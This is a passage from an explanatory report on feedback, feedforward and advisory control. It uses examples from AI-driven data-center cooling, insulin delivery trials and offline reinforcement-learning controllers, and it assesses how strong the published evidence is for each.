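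The classical theorem assumes that a perfect measurement passes through a channel with limited capacity, but in many plants the sensor itself limits the information. *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem to this case. It measures how much new information each reading adds about the unstable part of the system, given all earlier readings, and proves that the average must be at least the same sum of logarithms. No later estimator or controller can make up for a shortfall. For instance, a level gauge that shows "full" for anything above 90 percent provides almost no information in the range where an overflow begins, so a buyer should check the gauge before paying for a more sophisticated controller.

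### A gap that grows with the length of the job

Most real controllers have noisy sensors and a reason to keep each adjustment small. The standard model that includes both is the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) problem. The system follows a linear equation like the one above, the penalty for each step is Q·x² + R·u² for some weights Q and R, and the disturbances and sensor errors are normally distributed. The sensor reading is y(t) = c·x(t) + z(t), where z is the sensor error.

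The best policy for this problem estimates x with a Kalman filter, a formula that weighs each new reading against the model's prediction. The controller then multiplies the estimate by a fixed gain k, as if the estimate were the true value. Control theorists call this certainty-equivalent control. It is ordinary feedback in that the controller never acts just to learn something.

In *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations*, Maynard-Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2026) compare this policy with the best open-loop plan over T steps. They prove that the advantage of feedback is at least proportional to T in every non-degenerate LQG problem. Their main proof covers self-stabilizing systems. They note that the advantage can grow faster in unstable systems, because the open-loop plan gets worse with every step.

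The proof also gives the size of the advantage. At each step it equals

N·k²·(V₀ − V(t)),

where V₀ is the variance of x with no observations at all, V(t) is the uncertainty that remains after the readings so far, and N is a weight that combines the cost of adjusting now with the cost of the deviations that follow. Feedback is worth as much as the uncertainty it removes, so a sensor that removes half as much makes the loop half as valuable. In the opening example, with a = 0.9, free adjustments and perfect readings, N·k² is 0.81, V₀ is 5.26 and V(t) is zero. The product is 4.26, the same figure as before.

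In a self-stabilizing system, the fixed plan loses about 4.26 units per step in both the first week and the fiftieth, so the total loss grows with the length of the job only because there are more steps. An owner can therefore compare the loss per day with the daily cost of running the loop, regardless of how long the job lasts. The length does matter if feedback has a large upfront cost, such as a sensor or a simulator. Over a day of 288 steps, the advantage of feedback is about 1,230 units, which may not justify buying a sensor that would be well worth its price over a year.

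### When the controller has to act in order to see

In LQG, readings arrive whatever the controller does, but in many jobs what the controller can learn depends on its actions. An advertiser, for example, learns how receptive the public is from the response to its advertisements, so it learns nothing in a week without advertising. Control theorists call this the dual effect, because an action both moves the system and determines what the controller can learn. Choosing actions with both effects in mind is called dual control, and an exploratory action is called a probe.

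Maynard-Zhang and colleagues study a simple case, in which the reading is

y(t) = c·u(t)·x(t) + z(t).

The larger the action, the clearer the reading. If u(t) is zero, the reading is pure noise.

Ordinary feedback can make itself ineffective here. When the estimate of x is close to zero, the controller takes a small action. The small action produces a poor reading, so the estimate hardly moves and tends back toward zero, and the next action is smaller still. Eventually the controller does what the fixed plan would have done, even though the true deviation may be large.

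Whether this happens depends on a quantity the researchers call q, the strength of the information that ordinary feedback generates for itself:

q = a²k²c²V₀²/s²,

where s² is the variance of the sensor error. More precise sensors raise q, as do a larger gain and a system that wanders further when left alone. Let D = a + b·k be the share of a deviation that survives one step under feedback, where b is the effect of one unit of action. When the estimate is small, its average square changes from one step to the next by a factor of roughly D² + q. If that factor is below 1, the estimate dies away and takes the advantage of feedback with it.

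The researchers prove results for three ranges of q, separated by four thresholds. If the cost has no term that mixes x and u, the thresholds are

q₁ = (1 − a²)k²R/Q,
q₂ = (1 − a²)(1 − D²)/(2(1 − aD)),
q₃ = 1 − D²,
q₄ = 2e^γ − D²,

where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. The last column of the table works these out for the system in their simulations, which has a = 0.8 and sets b, c, Q, R and the variance of the disturbances to 1.

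| Range of q | Advantage of the best policy over the fixed plan | Advantage of ordinary feedback over the fixed plan | Range in the simulated system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below q₁ | At most a constant | At most a constant | Below 0.08 |
| Between q₂ and q₃ | Grows with T | At most a constant | 0.22 to 0.89 |
| Above q₄ | Grows with T | Grows with T | Above 3.45 |

Below q₁, the readings are so poor that no policy can gain more than a fixed amount over the whole job, so a long job can be given to a planner with almost no loss. Above q₄, ordinary feedback keeps producing the information it needs, provided the system starts with a known deviation to respond to, and the results are much the same as in LQG.

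Surprisingly, feedback has a large value in the middle range, but ordinary feedback captures almost none of it. The proof uses a policy that usually follows ordinary feedback and occasionally adds a probe. It probes only when the estimate is small, the uncertainty is high and the last probe was some time ago. It stops probing near the end of the job, when little time remains to use the information.

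In the simulated system, suppose that q = 0.5 and the estimate is zero, so ordinary feedback would do nothing, but the controller makes an adjustment of 0.25 as a probe. By the paper's formulas, the probe adds about 0.15 to the cost, and the reading it produces lowers later costs by about 0.19. The probe therefore reduces the total cost even before counting a second benefit, which is that it moves the system away from zero and so makes the next few ordinary actions larger and more informative. At q = 0.1, the same probe still adds 0.15, but the reading lowers later costs by only about 0.04.

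The simulations match this. At q = 0.5, with 2,000 runs per policy, the advantage of probing rose steadily as the job got longer, while the advantage of ordinary feedback leveled off. At q = 4, both rose. A simulated system with three variables showed the same pattern.

The proofs, however, cover only one variable and leave gaps between the thresholds. Nobody has proved how well ordinary feedback performs between q₃ and q₄, a wide range in the simulated system, though in the simulations its advantage began only around q₄. The controller is also given a, b and c from the start, which rarely happens outside a simulation. The model is an extreme case because a zero action reveals nothing, whereas a plant with even a mediocre independent thermometer gets some readings whatever the controller does.

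When a job in the middle range is divided, a reviewer who judges each action by its immediate effect would reject every probe, because a probe deliberately moves the system away from its set point. The remaining actions would do little better than a fixed plan. An owner who suspects that a job is in this range can agree in advance on how much probing to allow, or buy a sensor that works regardless of the action.

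Even the calculation at the start of this section may need a few probes. Suppose an operator has always responded to a deviation x with the adjustment −k·x. The records then follow x(t+1) = (a − b·k)·x(t) + w(t), and an analyst can recover a − b·k from them but not a and b separately. The analyst therefore cannot tell from the records what would happen without the operator. If the plant can tolerate it, a few hours of deliberately different responses would make it possible to estimate a and b separately.

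### Measuring the cause instead of the result

Feedforward can replace some feedback, and the same model shows how much. Suppose a sensor measures part of each disturbance in time to cancel it, and let r be that part's share of the variance. Feedforward alone cancels the measured part and lets the rest accumulate, so for a self-stabilizing system the variance settles at

(1 − r)/(1 − a²).

When r = a², this variance equals 1, the same as with perfect feedback at every step. With a = 0.9, a feedforward rule that removes 81 percent of the variance is as good as a controller that measures every deviation and corrects it at once. If an operator adds an hourly correction, the variance falls to 0.67, lower than with either feedforward or the fast feedback loop alone.

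With a = 1.1, feedforward can't replace feedback, because any part of a disturbance that the sensor misses keeps growing. Feedforward still leaves less for feedback to correct. With r = 0.81 and hourly corrections, it lowers the variance from 15.5 to 2.9, but the hourly corrections have to continue.

Cooling AI data centers is a good test because the heat rises quickly and its cause is easy to measure. When a large training job starts, thousands of processors go from idle to full power within seconds. A coolant distribution unit pumps coolant past the chips, and a conventional PID controller adjusts the unit after a sensor detects warmer coolant. According to Phaidra (2026), a Seattle company that sells AI control software for data centers, this takes three to five minutes, by which time the processors may already be slowing down to prevent overheating. Operators guard against this by running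 the coolant colder than necessary, which wastes energy.

Phaidra's software reads the electrical power each rack of processors draws. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, so a jump in power precedes a rise in temperature. The software changes the cooling unit's set points before the heat has fully reached the coolant. Phaidra reports that this cut the effective delay to under 10 seconds, and that during sudden increases in load the temperature overshot its target by 75 to 80 percent less than under a well-tuned PID controller. The tests ran on live systems, an NVIDIA cluster training language models and equipment belonging to the cloud company CoreWeave. Phaidra, NVIDIA, CoreWeave and the data center operator Applied Digital describe the method in a joint white paper, *AI Agents for Liquid-Cooled AI Factories*.

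Phaidra, the vendor, published these figures with its partners, and they vary between accounts. The product page *Liquid Cooling Agent* describes spikes of 5–6 °C that fell to about 1 °C. *Orchestrating AI factory cooling at gigawatt scale* (2026) describes a drop from 3–5 °C to less than 0.5 °C on a 100-megawatt cluster. The accounts may concern different sites, but all report a large improvement.

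The comparison also changes two things at once. The PID controller received only the coolant temperature, while Phaidra's software had the power reading and a learned rule for using it. An engineer could separate the two effects by giving a conventional controller the same power reading and a simple formula. Without that test, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the AI and how much from a better-placed sensor.

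A simulation by an engineer at Oracle suggests that a simple formula can substantially reduce overheating. The controller in Sunkara (2026), *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers*, uses an even earlier signal, the notice that scheduling software issues 20 to 60 seconds before a job starts. It multiplies the expected heat by a constant to get a coolant flow, then adds a correction based on the measured temperature. Sunkara simulated six racks that shared one cooling unit and compared this controller with a conventional one in 120 pairs of trials, giving both the same jobs in each pair. The new controller cut the time above the temperature limit by 56 percent and the accumulated overshoot by 60 percent. Sunkara estimates that it used 25 percent more pumping energy.

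Feedback works poorly in that simulation because the rack heats up faster than the loop can respond. At a coolant flow of 0.1 kilograms a second, Sunkara's equations give a rack a time constant of about 28 seconds, while the feedback loop has a delay of 40 seconds. When a job starts, the rack therefore completes about three quarters of its temperature rise before the first correction arrives, and no tuning of the feedback can change that.

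The size of the benefit is less certain. The conventional controller let racks exceed the limit 45 percent of the time, which no operator would accept, so a better baseline might have shown a smaller benefit. Sunkara writes that the new controller's temperature correction is deliberately weaker than the conventional one's, but the listed settings make its immediate response 50 percent stronger (0.018 against 0.012). Some of the improvement may have come from stronger feedback and more coolant rather than from the advance notice.

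Both systems still use feedback. Sunkara keeps the temperature correction because feedforward alone drifts when the model is wrong or something unexpected happens. According to Phaidra's *Creating AI agents for gigawatt-scale AI factories with NVIDIA Omniverse DSX Blueprint* (2025), the company trained its software in simulation and then let it improve for several hours on the working system, so observed results shaped the rule. Feedforward lets feedback work more slowly. It uses the power reading to handle sudden jumps, and the remaining errors, from causes like wear, fouled pipes and a slightly wrong constant, develop slowly enough for a person to correct.

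## Recommendations that people carry out

When errors develop slowly, a person has time to act on a program's recommendations, as in the advisory mode that Evonik uses in Marl. Even if the program calculates exactly what an automatic controller would, the plant receives different actions, because people act later than a machine, change fewer settings at a time and skip some recommendations.

### What reaches the plant

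A recommendation fits the plant as it was when the program took its readings. If the operator acts on it forty minutes later, the plant may need something else. The earlier calculation of delay showed that acting on old readings can do more harm than acting rarely on fresh ones. The program should therefore recalculate the recommendation when the operator is ready to act.

Operators also like round numbers, which turns out to matter little. In the one-equation model used earlier, a controller that cancels each deviation at every step leaves a variance of 1. Suppose an operator does the same but rounds each adjustment to the nearest multiple of Δ. The rounding error lies anywhere between −Δ/2 and Δ/2 and has a variance of about Δ²/12, so the total becomes

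1 + Δ²/12.

If Δ is as large as a typical disturbance (one standard deviation), the variance rises only to 1.08. If Δ is twice that size, the variance is 1.33.

Leaving some controls alone can reduce savings much more. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (Jadhav and Liu, 2026) simulated the cooling of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Optimizing pump flow and water temperature together saved 30.1 percent of the energy in the model. Limiting how fast the settings could change reduced the saving to 27.8 percent, while optimizing the flow alone reduced it to 20.4 percent. The model treats each operating point as steady, so it leaves out the harm from changing settings late. Its baseline is also easy to improve on, since Frontier's pumps run at one fixed setting in winter and a higher one in summer. Even advice that changed the flow once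 a day might capture a good part of that saving.

Some systems have too many controls for anyone to set by hand. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, a 2018 conference paper by Lazic, Lu and colleagues, describes a Google server floor with many dozens of air-handling units, each with a fan and a water valve. The controller recalculates every setting every 30 seconds. With fifty units, that would be 12,000 settings an hour. An operator could at best enter a summary, such as one fan speed for the whole floor.

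The cost of skipped recommendations depends heavily on how often new ones come. Let q be the share that operators skip, and suppose that they skip at random and do nothing instead. With a recommendation at every step, the variance V satisfies

V = 1 + q·a²·V, so V = 1/(1 − q·a²).

The table gives this result for five-minute steps, along with the corresponding averages for hourly recommendations.

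| Recommendations | None skipped | 5% skipped | 20% skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 5 minutes, a = 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.04 | 1.2 |
| Every hour, a = 0.9 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| Every 5 minutes, a = 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.06 | 1.3 |
| Every hour, a = 1.1 | 15.5 | 33 | grows without limit |

A self-stabilizing system can tolerate operators skipping many recommendations, and so can an unstable one that gets a new recommendation every five minutes. But if the unstable system gets recommendations only once an hour, the square of a deviation grows almost tenfold between them, so the variance grows without bound once operators skip more than about one in ten.

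Real operators don't skip recommendations at random. The result is worse than in the table if the night shift ignores the screen for eight hours, and better if an operator refuses a recommendation because of a leaking valve that no sensor reports.

Refusals can also slow the program's learning, because operators are most likely to refuse unfamiliar settings, which leaves little except familiar ones in the records. Lazic and colleagues show how much varied data can matter. They trained one model on three hours of deliberate random variation within safe limits, and another on a week of ordinary operation. When the controller ran the floor with the first model, its cost function was about 7 percent lower than with the second, although the first model had far less data.

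### Google's cooling system, 2016 to 2018

Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, announced Google's advisory system on behalf of DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. Developers had trained neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors to predict power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a building's total energy use to its computers' energy use. Two other groups of networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to rule out actions that would break the operating limits.

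Evans and Gao reported 40 percent less energy for cooling and a 15 percent cut in PUE overhead, the part of the ratio above 1. The two figures imply that cooling made up about three eighths of the overhead at the test site. Their evidence was a graph of one "typical day" at a working data center, where PUE fell when the recommendations were switched on and rose when they were switched off. Switching them on and off avoids the equipment changes that can affect a before-and-after comparison. But weather and computing load change within a day, and their announcement doesn't give the number of days tested. It also describes the saving both as "up to" 40 percent and as consistently 40 percent.

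Two years later, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) reported that Google had moved from recommendations to direct control. The operators had learned from the recommendations, for instance to spread the cooling load across more machines. But they told the developers that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether they could get similar savings without making the changes by hand.

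In the new system, software in the cloud reads the sensors every five minutes, predicts how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and picks the best combination within the safety limits. It discards actions whose effects it cannot predict with confidence. The data center's local control system checks each instruction again before carrying it out. Operators can switch off AI control at any time, and the local rules then take over.

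Gasparik and colleagues reported that the energy needed for each unit of cooling was 12 percent below a historical baseline at launch and around 30 percent below it nine months later. Google had kept the software within a narrower operating range than it might have used, accepting smaller savings in return for safety.

The figures don't show whether advice or direct control saves more, because the sites, operating limits, measures and baselines all differ. People sometimes cite this history as proof that direct control saves more, even though the advisory figure is higher. The rise from 12 to 30 percent happened entirely under direct control. Gasparik and colleagues attribute it to more data, but the season also changed over those nine months, and one of the operators they quote was impressed by how the software used winter weather to produce colder water.

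Neither announcement gives the share of the time that operators followed the advice. Suppose, for illustration, that advice saved 40 percent while people followed it and that direct control at the same site saved 30 percent all the time. Advice would then save more overall only if operators followed it more than three quarters of the time. The complaint about effort suggests that they might not have followed it that often, but it doesn't show how often they did.

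### Doubts about the Google evidence

Jadhav and Liu write that Lazic and colleagues criticized the 40 percent claim for its lack of peer review and reproducibility, but the paper they cite, *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (2018), contains no such criticism. Lazic and colleagues, who also worked at Google, write that DeepMind "demonstrated" that machine learning could improve PUE, and they cite a 2014 white paper rather than the 2016 announcement. They present their own work on fans and valves as complementary. In the NIPS reviews, one of the three referees asked for a comparison with DeepMind's system, but none read the paper as an attack on it.

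The objection is reasonable no matter who made it first, because Evans and Gao's announcement alone doesn't give outsiders enough information to check the result. They promised a later publication on the method.

Jadhav and Liu also credit Lazic and colleagues with a "rigorously documented" cost reduction of 17.9 percent. That matches a fall from 142.2 to 116.7 in the quantity the controller was minimizing, which is a sum of squared terms, not an amount of money. In money, the new controllers cost 6 to 9 percent less than the old ones. The comparison covered about a day of each new controller and a week of the old ones, and Lazic and colleagues say that a precise figure needs longer experiments.

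It is also unclear whether the software used reinforcement learning. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) declines to count Google's data-center cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning unless a public primary source shows that it wasn't predictive control. Rawat does count later trials in two commercial buildings, run with the equipment maker Trane. The 2018 announcement describes software that predicts the results of possible actions and picks the best, which fits predictive control well. This doubt affects what the case shows about reinforcement learning, but not the size of the savings or the difference between advice and direct control.

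### Insulin: continuous adjustment

Insulin dosing offers better evidence because researchers have run randomized trials. People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin and must take it by injection or pump. Too little leaves their blood glucose high, which damages the body over years, and too much can make it dangerously low within hours (hypoglycemia). A sensor under the skin can report glucose every few minutes. Researchers usually measure glucose control by time in range, the share of the day with glucose between 3.9 and 10.0 millimoles per liter. The HbA1c blood test reflects average glucose over roughly the past three months.

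Treatment of type 1 diabetes has a fast loop and a slow one. In the fast loop, somebody decides how much insulin to give now, based on the latest glucose reading, a meal or exercise. In the slow loop, somebody revises the settings behind those doses, such as the daily background dose and the amount of insulin per gram of carbohydrate. Clinicians typically do this only every several months, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Decision Support Systems for Type 1 Diabetes* (Tyler and Jacobs, 2020).

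The review *New closed-loop insulin systems* describes a 2019 trial that isolates the fast loop well. The trial followed 168 people aged 14 or older for six months, all with a pump and a glucose sensor. In one group an algorithm adjusted the insulin, while in the other the patients read the sensor and adjusted the insulin themselves. Time in range rose from 61 to 71 percent with the algorithm, a gain of 2.4 hours a day, and stayed at 59 percent without it. The algorithm group also spent less time in hypoglycemia and had better HbA1c, and every participant completed the study.

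Shorter trials had similar results. In *Comparison Between Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System (the Artificial Pancreas) and Sensor-Augmented Pump*, 36 adults spent 12 days on automatic delivery and 12 days on a sensor-augmented pump. Automatic delivery raised time in range from 61 to 69 percent and cut time below 3.9 mmol/L from 3.5 to 1.6 percent, although the system was working only 90 percent of the time. In *Day-and-night glycaemic control with closed-loop insulin delivery versus conventional insulin pump therapy*, time in range was 76.2 percent with automatic delivery and 65.6 percent with the usual pump. Only 11 of the 29 participants normally used a glucose sensor, so the extra readings they had during automatic delivery may explain part of that difference.

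The benefit extends to type 2 diabetes. *Fully automated closed-loop glucose control compared with standard insulin therapy* covers 26 people with type 2 diabetes on dialysis. They spent 52.8 percent of the time in a narrower target range with automatic delivery and 37.7 percent with standard treatment. *The Artificial Pancreas and Type 1 Diabetes* warns against ranking such results, because the trials differ in design and in how well the participants were doing at the start.

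Most of these patients still announce their meals, which gives the fast loop feedforward input. In a pilot with six adults, a fully automatic system kept glucose in range 67.7 percent of the time without meal announcements and 70.5 percent with simplified ones. Six people are too few to establish a difference that small, but a person can evidently give a loop useful information without approving each action.

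### Insulin: periodic advice

In the slow loop, software can do about as well as specialists. *Transparency and Validity of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pediatric Diabetes* summarizes a six-month trial published in 2020, in which Nimri and colleagues studied 108 pump users aged 10 to 21 (another review, *Utility and precision evidence of technology*, gives the number as 122). Half had their settings revised every few weeks on the advice of software and half on the advice of physicians. The software was not inferior in keeping glucose in range or in limiting hypoglycemia, and the software group had fewer severe adverse events. Both groups received advice at the same slow pace, so the trial does not show what faster adjustment would add.

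*A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses in adults* (Kobayati, El Fathi and colleagues, 2025) tested weekly advice on 84 adults who injected insulin and had an HbA1c of at least 7.5 percent. All used a glucose sensor and an app that calculated doses. For half of them, an algorithm also analyzed the past week's data and recommended new settings for the next week. After 12 weeks, average HbA1c had fallen from 8.6 to 8.1 percent with the weekly advice and from 8.6 to 8.5 percent without it. Adjusted for starting values, the difference was 0.40 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.75. No one in either group had severe hypoglycemia or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin.

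Time in range did not differ between the groups, and neither did the swings in glucose. A standard identity helps to explain how HbA1c could improve anyway:

average squared deviation = (average deviation)² + variance.

A background dose that is always too low raises glucose every day, like the steady push from the leaking valve in the earlier model. Weekly advice can correct the dose, which lowers the first term. It cannot respond to a single meal, so the second term does not change. Kobayati and colleagues give a similar explanation, and contrast their weekly changes with pumps that adjust every 5 to 10 minutes. They add that the trial may have been too small, and its sensors too inaccurate, to detect a change in time in range.

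Revising the settings more often can help a great deal. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) reviews seven randomized trials. In one, people with type 2 diabetes reported their morning glucose to a voice assistant at home, which adjusted their daily insulin dose by rules that clinicians had approved. Over eight weeks they received an average of 7.3 adjustments, compared with 1.6 under usual care, and 81 percent reached their glucose target, compared with 25 percent. The trial was small and relied on what patients reported. But the rules came from ordinary guidelines, so the improvement likely came from more frequent adjustment rather than better advice.

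Software that advises on individual doses has a weaker record in type 1 diabetes. The table also shows the share of recommendations that people accepted. The ABC4D and PEPPER apps adapt their mealtime dose advice to the user's earlier results.

| Advice | Participants | Compared with | Time in range | Advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly settings (Kobayati and colleagues) | 84 adults, type 1, 12 weeks | Fixed calculator | No significant difference | 92% |
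| Mealtime doses, ABC4D | 33 adults analyzed, type 1, 12 weeks with each | Fixed calculator | Change of +0.1 points against +1.9, not significant | 79%, against 94% for the fixed calculator |
| Mealtime doses, PEPPER | 54 adults, type 1, 12 weeks with each | Fixed calculator | 62.5% against 58.4%, not significant | 87% |
| Doses in hospital | Inpatients, type 2, 5 days | Senior endocrinologists | 76.4% against 73.6%, not inferior | 99%, by physicians |

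In a three-month, 80-person trial of a similar system, also covered in *Utility and precision evidence of technology*, time in range did not improve significantly either.

Rodrigues and colleagues suggest that advice gives variable results because it depends on whether people accept it. That fits ABC4D, whose users followed the adaptive advice less often than the fixed calculator's and cut the recommended doses more. It fits PEPPER less well, since users accepted 87 percent of the advice without measurable benefit, although that trial ended early and lost many participants. Another likely reason is that nobody acts between meals or overnight, so glucose goes uncorrected for most of the day even if a patient accepts every mealtime dose. These trials compared one kind of advice with another, so they can't show how advice compares with no advice.

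Equipment accounts for part of the gap between advice and automatic delivery. A pump can change its rate at any time, but a person who injects background insulin once a day cannot reduce the dose after injecting it. None of these trials compared the same software acting automatically in one group and only advising in another. One trial reviewed by Rodrigues and colleagues came fairly close. It compared two automatic systems that respond to exercise, one of which asked the user to confirm that exercise had begun. Time with low glucose during a 12-hour session did not differ significantly (1.3 percent without confirmation, 2.5 percent with it). Average glucose in the two hours after exercise was lower without confirmation, but time in range over the full 76 hours was higher with it (75.5 percent against 71.2). The dosing algorithms also differed, so the trial is limited evidence about confirmation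 itself, but it gives no sign that asking for occasional confirmation makes a fast loop much less effective.

The insulin evidence therefore supports using a person or a weekly program in the slow loop to correct settings that are persistently wrong. The gain of around ten points in time in range comes from trials in which a machine adjusted the dose every few minutes.

### Signs that advisory mode is failing

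An owner can detect most problems from a log. For each recommendation, the log should record the time of the reading, the recommended action, the time and size of the action taken, the reason for any refusal and the result after the loop has settled.

| Sign | Measurement | Cause for concern |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped advice | Share of recommendations carried out, by week and by shift | A falling share, or one shift far below the others |
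| Late action | Time from the reading to the action, including the slowest tenth of cases | Delays close to the time in which a deviation halves or doubles |
| Timid action | Size of the action taken divided by the size recommended | A ratio that stays well below 1 |
| Stale advice | Difference between the recommendation and a fresh calculation at the moment of action | A difference large enough to change the decision |
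| Persistent errors | Correlation between each deviation and the next | More correlation than the loop's own delay explains |

The last measurement, the correlation between successive deviations, works even if operators fill in the log carelessly. In the one-equation model, a controller that corrects everything at each step leaves only new disturbances, so successive deviations are uncorrelated. If operators skip a share q of the recommendations at random, the correlation is q·a. With a = 0.9 and five-minute readings, it is 0.18 when they skip a fifth, about 0.8 when they correct only once an hour, and 0.9 when nobody acts. A rising correlation means that errors are lasting longer, whatever the reason.

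Very high acceptance is harder to interpret. In the trial by Kobayati and colleagues, clinicians had to approve any change that moved a setting more than 30 percent from its last approved value. They approved all 50 such changes without modification. The advice may have been good every time, or the review may have added only delay. Fifty approvals are compatible with a true rejection rate of up to about 6 percent, which could matter if the rejected cases were the dangerous ones. A plant owner can test reviewers on a simulator by mixing in recommendations known to be bad and counting how many they catch.

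It is tempting to judge the advice by comparing the hours when operators followed it with the hours when they didn't. But operators tend to refuse advice when something unusual is happening, so those hours would differ anyway. A fairer test switches the recommendations on and off for whole days in random order, and counts every hour of the "on" days, including those in which operators ignored the screen. The number of days needed for each setting is roughly

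n = 16·(σ/δ)²,

where σ is the ordinary day-to-day variation and δ the smallest saving worth detecting. If energy use varies by 5 percent from day to day after allowing for weather and load, a saving of 5 percent takes 16 days of each kind to detect reliably, and a saving of 2 percent takes 100. Days on which the software controls the plant directly, within the same limits, can be added as a third setting. The difference between those days and the advisory days is the loss that comes from having people carry out the actions, which the Google figures cannot provide.

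## Delivering a controller instead of decisions

A finished controller runs a fast loop without people or an AI system. Developers may use AI to produce the controller, but after the handover, fixed code makes every decision, 288 a day if it acts every five minutes. AI-written scheduling code for computing clusters works the same way.

Delivering a controller is the best way to divide a job with a fast loop. The installed code reacts to a disturbance as quickly as a connected AI system would, and nobody has to approve its actions. The owner gives up only what the AI would have learned from the plant after the handover. How much that matters depends on how the plant changes.

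### What a fixed controller loses when the plant changes

The one-equation model gives a first estimate. Let b be the effect of one unit of adjustment, so that

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t) + w(t).

Suppose the developer finds that b = 1 and delivers the rule u(t) = −a·x(t), which cancels every deviation. Later the equipment wears and b falls. Each correction then leaves a share a(1 − b) of the deviation, and the variance becomes

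1/(1 − a²(1 − b)²).

A drifting sensor has a different effect. If it reads too high by δ, the controller keeps correcting a deviation that does not exist, and the average squared deviation becomes

1 + a²δ².

The table measures sensor errors in units of a typical disturbance (one standard deviation).

| Change after the handover | Average squared deviation, a = 0.9 | Average squared deviation, a = 1.1 |
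|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Adjustments lose a fifth of their effect | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| Adjustments lose half of their effect | 1.25 | 1.43 |
| Sensor off by 1 unit | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Sensor off by 2 units | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Controller switched off | 5.3 | grows without limit |

If a valve or heat exchanger loses a fifth of its effect, the plant hardly needs a new controller, because feedback makes up most of the difference. But feedback cannot correct a sensor error. With a = 0.9, a sensor offset of two units removes about three quarters of the controller's benefit.

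The model also leaves out the search for the cheapest way to run the plant. A thermometer shows whether a server room is too warm, but not whether other fan and valve settings would have kept it as cool with less electricity. If the most efficient settings change, a fixed controller still holds the temperature but wastes energy without any visible error.

### A controller learned from old logs

The clearest test of a finished controller in a working data center took place in China in 2024. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They trained controllers for two server rooms that host a large video-sharing site, using a method that learns from a fixed record of past operation without experimenting on the plant. The record had a reading every five minutes for 20 months in one room and 15 months in the other,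 giving about 180,000 and 140,000 samples.

Each room has 10 or 11 air-cooling units, and the controller sets a fan speed and a cold-water valve on each. The researchers scored every moment in the record with a reward,

r = r₀ − β₁ Σ f³ − β₂ Σ ln(1 + e^(T − T_max)) − β₃ Σ o − β₄ Σ ln(1 + e^(L − L_max)).

Here f is a fan speed, o a valve opening, T a temperature in the cold aisles (the corridors from which servers draw their air) and L the temperature of the air leaving a cooling unit. The constant r₀ keeps the reward positive, and the β's are weights. Fan speed is cubed because fan power is proportional to the cube of speed, so a fan that runs 10 percent slower uses about 27 percent less power. The logarithmic terms are close to zero when the temperature is well below its limit and rise by about one for every degree above it.

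The main danger in learning from logs is an overly high estimate for an action that nobody ever took. The record contains nothing to contradict the estimate, and training searches for high estimates. Zhan and colleagues therefore chose the policy π that maximizes

λ·Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)² − ℓ(s, π(s)),

where s is the state of the room, a the action in the record and Q the estimated long-run reward. The middle term penalizes departures from past practice. The last term, ℓ, comes from physics. The researchers trained one model to predict changes forward in time and another to predict them backward, and ℓ is large when the two disagree, which suggests that an action lies outside what the models understand. A larger λ lets the controller depart further from past practice.

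Before connecting a controller, the researchers tested candidates against the record and inspected their proposed actions without carrying them out. The data center's operator let the researchers control four cooling units per room, then six, then all. The installed code averages each new output with the previous four. This smooths the commands, but the outputs averaged into each command are ten minutes old on average. The controller also reads the servers' power use, so it combines feedback with feedforward.

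Zhan and colleagues measured the cooling units' energy use as a percentage of the servers' energy use. Under the existing PID controllers, this ratio was about 4.4 percent in one room and 6.0 percent in the other. It fell by 14 to 18 percent with four units under the new controller, by 16 percent with six, and by 20 to 21 percent with all of them. Jadhav and Liu cite these results as a saving of 14 to 21 percent. The cold aisles never exceeded their limit in more than 2,000 hours of operation.

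The lower end of that range is more reliable. The researchers measured the PID controllers on two days in May and tested the four-unit version on the next three days. They tested the full version in October and November but compared it with the same two days in May. They also ran the four-unit version for two weeks in June and the PID controllers for the following two weeks, and the four-unit version used less energy at every level of server load.

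The percentages cover only the air-cooling units, not the chillers that supply their cold water, so the total saving was about 1 percent of the servers' energy. The new controller tended to slow the fans and open the water valves slightly, which could have shifted work to the chillers. When it took over, the chilled-water pumps and water temperature stayed steady, so any shift was probably small. The PID controllers were also easy to improve on, since some had kept their fans at almost the same speed for long periods.

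Zhan and colleagues compared their method with PID control, Google's predictive controller and four other learning methods on a 22-server test installation, for six hours at each of three loads. Two of the other learned controllers saved energy but let the cold aisle get too warm. An owner who ranked controllers by energy use, without a limit on temperature, might have picked one of those.

The longest continuous run the researchers describe lasted two weeks. The trial shows that a controller learned entirely from logs can work when it is handed over, but not how long it keeps working well. Zhan and colleagues suggest collecting new records and retraining every few months.

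### Testing controllers in a digital twin

Zhan and colleagues used no simulation because they consider simulators of server rooms too costly to build accurately and too different from the real rooms. In *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue that the logs are the greater problem, because routine operation covers so few situations that a controller trained on them may fail in other situations. They propose training and testing controllers in a digital twin, a simulation of one particular plant that engineers keep matched to the plant's sensor readings.

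Both problems can be overcome. Logs were enough to train a controller for the server rooms in China, and the controllers at Yokkaichi and Fadhili learned in simulators before running real chemical equipment. But a distillation column is easier to simulate than a server room, because it comes with design data and its physics is well known, while a server room's airflow depends on where people have put the servers.

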